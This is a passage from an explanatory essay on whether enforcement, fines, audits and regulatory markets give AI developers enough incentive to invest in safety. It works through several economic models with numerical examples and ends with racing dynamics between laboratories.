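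There is more research on laws that require companies to tell people about a breach. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states that adopted such laws at different times and found that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. Companies may have improved their security to avoid embarrassment, but warned customers could also have protected themselves, so the fall doesn't measure spending. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) used a closer measure of spending, the software on companies' web servers, and found only a small shift towards newer versions.

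Both effects are modest, and they come from laws that reveal companies' failures to their customers. Under California's AI law, developers report incidents to a state office instead, so they have less reason to fear publicity when they file.

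## Models of AI safety investment under imperfect enforcement

Nobody has measured whether enforcement changes what AI developers spend on safety, so economists and computer scientists have built models of how developers choose that spending. Most of these models assume perfect enforcement, meaning that every firm covered by a rule obeys it, and so leave out the chance of being caught. Evidence from factories, paper mills and Gujarat's auditors gives this assumption little support.

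### A weak rule on one of two firms

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a product that two firms develop in turn. A model maker builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to split the revenue, the model maker invests in safety, and then the specialist invests further. If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing.

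In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows what happens if the firms split the revenue equally.

| Rule | Safety added by model maker | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
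| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Model maker must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever the model maker has invested. If the model maker invested nothing, the product's safety would be only 0.25 and the model maker's revenue would halve, so it invests too. A minimum safety level of 0.49 imposed on the specialist removes this incentive, because the specialist must then bring the product up to 0.49 or leave the market. The model maker can invest nothing, losing 0.005 in revenue but saving 0.063 in costs. The specialist stays because it still makes a small profit.

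When the firms split the revenue equally, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a floor of 0.38 lowers it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor lowers safety however the firms divide the revenue, unless one firm takes all of it. A floor at or above the unregulated level can't lower safety.

Requiring both firms to invest a minimum amount in safety can double safety and raise both firms' profits. The firms couldn't achieve this by agreement, because once the model maker had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25. The rule makes the specialist's promise to invest more believable, which may be one reason AI companies sometimes ask for regulation.

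### Competing specialists

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such backfire. It considers one provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider invests in safety and then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms also invest in safety and decide how much to produce. Only the firms bear the losses from accidents, such as fines or lost reputation after a chatbot gives bad legal advice.

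The provider still has a reason to invest, because it can charge a higher fee for a safer model. But the firms keep part of the gain, so the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The firms tend to invest more than would be best for the industry, because lower accident costs help each of them take business from the others.

A minimum safety standard for the firms raises investment only if they don't already meet it. Audits that hold the provider to a minimum standard never reduce total safety investment, and higher fines for accidents increase it. But all of these measures cut profits, and a very strict rule could drive the provider out of the market. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider has no effect on investment, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees.

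Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. Much of the disagreement also seems to come from how the specialist responds to a careless provider. Tsoy's firms raise the product to their preferred level of safety with or without a rule, so a low floor gives the provider no new opportunity to leave the work to them. In the earlier model, the specialist fills the gap only if a floor requires it.

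The timing of the bargain matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, firms fix their shares before anyone invests, so the model maker keeps its share even if it does nothing. In Tsoy's paper, the provider bargains after investing, when a less safe model is worth less to the buyer.

Which economic model fits better therefore depends on the contract and on whether a specialist can repair an unsafe AI model. A travel agency can probably train its chatbot not to give legal advice, but it probably can't remove an AI model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophic risks.

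### Adding detection to the two-firm game

Laufer and colleagues treat the floor as a hard limit. Tsoy assumes an audit with fines large enough to make everyone comply, and lists this assumption among the model's limitations. Relaxing it changes the results.

Under the rule that requires 0.5 from the model maker and a final level of 1 from the specialist, the specialist earns 0.25 if it obeys and 0.313 if it adds only 0.25 to the model maker's 0.5. If the regulator catches one cheat in five, the penalty must be at least 0.313 to deter cheating, which is everything the specialist would earn by cheating. If the specialist does cheat, the model maker earns 0.125, less than the 0.188 it would have earned with no rule, so a model maker that expects cheating has no reason to welcome the rule.

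Under the 0.49 floor, the backfire also depends on how much the model maker trusts the regulator to make the specialist comply. With an equal split, the model maker gains by doing nothing if it puts the chance of compliance above about 52%. If it does nothing and the specialist ignores the rule, safety falls to 0.25, half the unregulated level.

### Paying inspectors for what they catch

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market, a proposal in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire private regulators to show that they meet them. A regulator can invest in good tools and staff, at a cost of 1, or save the money. In the main example, a regulator that invests catches 60% of unsafe companies, and one that saves the money catches none. A company caught being unsafe must slow to half the speed of a safe one, which puts it at a disadvantage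 in the race to market.

One modelling approach assumes that companies see how good their regulator is before they choose how safe to be. The threat of enforcement then works like an announced inspection rate, which avoids the main problem of the inspection game. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether developers have deleted people's data, instead assumes that neither side sees the other's choice, as with an unannounced visit.

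Suppose a private regulator must invest 1 to regulate well, and the government pays it a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company it catches. Companies behave safely when they face a good regulator, so that regulator catches nobody and loses its investment. A regulator that invests nothing also earns nothing, but it loses nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

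Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators routinely and taking the money back if they miss a violation. A regulator that invests in detecting violations then earns 0.2, a payment of 1.2 minus the investment cost of 1, because the companies it watches behave safely. A regulator that doesn't invest earns less, because the companies it watches are unsafe and it loses its payment when it misses their violations.

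This requires a government that can find what the private regulator missed. Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs its own capacity to monitor companies, but their model assumes it finds every miss. If it found only half, a bad regulator would keep an average of 0.6 from a payment of 1.2, and investing would no longer be worthwhile. To restore the incentive, the payment would have to rise above 2, or the government would have to find at least 83% of missed violations at a payment of 1.2. The Gujarat reform managed with rechecks of a fifth of readings, but auditors there stood to lose future work as well as one fee.

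### Evidence that the developer controls

Regulators can rarely punish a failure without evidence, and AI companies hold most of it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that chooses how open to be to audits and how much to do to prevent harm. Its customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. The vendor's effort to prevent harm is

e = (λF/k)(H + Δ),

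where λF is the size of the penalty, k measures how quickly the cost of effort rises, H reflects the chance that the vendor's records and the customer's monitoring produce usable evidence, and Δ is the pressure from independent audits.

The vendor is only as open as its customers require, because extra openness costs money and makes punishment more likely. A customer that can't easily switch to another vendor also gains little from monitoring, so H falls. As a result, the vendor produces the required documents but does too little to prevent harm, which Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance.

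In the model's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor makes no effort. It is 37% if customers are locked in and nobody independent audits the vendor, and 27% if switching is easier. Adding an independent audit as strong as certain detection brings it to zero. The numbers are illustrative, but the model fits the gap between audit reports and actual conditions in Gujarat. It also suggests that a regulator relying on companies' published safety frameworks will get good frameworks but learn little about the work behind them.

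### Whether a fine can pay for safety work

None of these models gives an amount in dollars. Consider a developer that uses $20 billion of research compute a year and has revenue of $50 billion. Moving one percentage point of that compute to safety costs $200 million. By the logic of the simple safety-budget model, this is worthwhile if

d(pF + L) > C,

where C is the $200 million and d is the fall in the chance of a failure. As before, p is the chance of being caught and fined, F is the fine, and L is the developer's own losses.

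Leaving L aside, a fine of $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation, can't justify the work however likely the fine is, because the work costs 200 times as much. For fines to match that cost, the state would have to be certain to punish 200 separate violations. The same fine could easily justify paying a lawyer to file the required reports, and proxy compliance would appear in a budget as this kind of spending.

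For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a fine of 3%, the EU's maximum, would be $1.5 billion. Avoiding that fine justifies $200 million of safety work if the work cuts the chance of being fined by about 13 percentage points. If the regulator catches and fines every failure, the chance of a failure must also fall by 13 points, for example from 30% to 17%. If it fines half of them, the chance must fall by 27 points. If it fines one in ten, the expected fine is only $150 million even when a failure is certain, so the fine doesn't justify spending $200 million to prevent it.

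Regulators can do better by requiring the work itself. If a developer that does the work can't be fined for omitting it, a 13% chance of catching the omission is enough. But regulators then have to know which work to require and be able to check it.

If the EU reduced its maximum fine as steeply as the British regulator reduced the British Airways penalty, the developer would pay about $167 million. That would be too little to justify the work, even if the developer were certain to be fined.

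Fines based on revenue are weakest against developers whose spending far exceeds their revenue. For a company with $1 billion in revenue and $4 billion of research compute, devoting one more percentage point of that compute to safety costs $40 million, while the maximum fine is about $30 million.

The developer's own losses can matter more than any of this. For a fine of $1.5 billion, the next table shows how far the chance of a failure must fall to justify spending the $200 million.

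| Chance that the regulator fines a failure (p) | No other losses | Other losses of $1 billion | Other losses of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 points | 8 points | 3.1 points |
| 50% | 27 points | 11 points | 3.5 points |
| 10% | Not possible | 17 points | 3.9 points |
| 0% | Not possible | 20 points | 4 points |

If a failure would cost the developer $5 billion in lost customers and lawsuits, the regulator hardly affects how much it spends on safety. Enforcement matters most for failures that mainly hurt other people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and courts are also least likely to hold a developer liable for these harms. Liability is also a weak incentive to prevent the largest disasters. A developer worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion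 of damage, so its owners have reason to consider at most a tenth of that damage when they decide what to spend on safety.

Losing access to a market can be a larger threat than a fine. Suppose Europe provides a fifth of the developer's revenue, or $10 billion a year, and half of that is left after the cost of serving customers. A six-month block on sales would cost the developer $2.5 billion. If a failure were certain to bring both the block and the maximum fine, cutting the chance of failure by five percentage points would be enough to justify the work. Managers would still have to believe that the Commission was willing to block sales, which would also inconvenience European customers.

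### What managers would have to believe

A new regulator's first cases can quickly change the managers' estimate of p. Suppose they think it equally likely that the regulator fines half of all failures or 5% of them, so their estimate is 27.5%. Safety work that cuts the chance of a failure from 40% to 10% would then save them about $124 million in expected fines, which is less than its $200 million cost, so they don't do it.

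If the regulator then fines a rival for a failure, their estimate rises to 46% and the saving to about $207 million, just enough to justify the work. If it does not fine the rival, the estimate falls to about 20% and the saving to $92 million. A single fine seems to have had the same effect on American paper mills, though the sums were smaller.

Real managers may not maximise their expected payoff, as this model assumes. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which models how a regulator can judge compliance from a limited number of tests, makes the same assumption about AI providers but lists risk aversion and limited rationality as possible exceptions. A risk-averse manager might spend the $200 million at a lower p than the table implies.

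Experiments with AI agents can't fill this gap, because they test how language models respond to a described game, not how companies respond to inspectors. The results could also change with the next model. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Mistral Large played users, developers and regulators with fixed payoffs, and the two models behaved differently. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested a smaller model in a game about an AI race and found that it could recall the rules almost perfectly but often lost track of the current state of the game.

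### The cost of falling behind

The $200 million is the purchase price of the compute. A developer that can get more chips can pay it and leave its other research alone. One that can't must take the compute from research that makes its models more capable, and its loss is then whatever that research was worth in the race with its rivals.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each chooses how much of its compute to devote to capability research. The model covers the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A rule holding all three to the same lower share of compute for research would lengthen the period to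 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the rivalry so that the laboratories would race at that speed. The results therefore show what follows if developers race that hard, not whether they do. Within the model, a month's delay at full speed would cut the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 0.083. With no prize for arriving first, a laboratory would accept the delay for a cut of only 0.0075, and rivalry explains most of the difference.

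In Gan's model, more safety spending helps less than slowing down does. If every laboratory raised safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. This result assumes that safety research has steeply diminishing returns, so that four times the compute produces knowledge only 1.5 times as fast. The White House accord doesn't slow the race in the model, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

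Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of what falling behind costs a laboratory. Moving one percentage point of its total compute out of capability research delays its arrival by about 0.11 months, or three days. If research uses half of all compute, as in Gan's baseline, moving one percentage point of research compute causes about half that delay, a little under two days. The lost research is then worth more than $200 million if a month's lead is worth more than about $3.6 billion. If a month's lead is worth $10 billion, which is 1% of the value of a $1 trillion company, the lost research is worth about $560 million. Even if a failure were certain to bring a $1.5 billion fine, the fine would then justify the safety work only if the work cut the chance of a failure by at least 37 percentage points.

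Much of that $560 million disappears if every rival has to do the same, because no developer falls behind the others. In the model, one laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partway. Managers therefore have to estimate how likely the regulator is to catch their competitors as well as their own laboratory. A developer that expects its rivals to be punished for cutting corners can spend more on safety at any given fine. It has less reason to expect this if some rivals are in countries where the rule doesn't apply.
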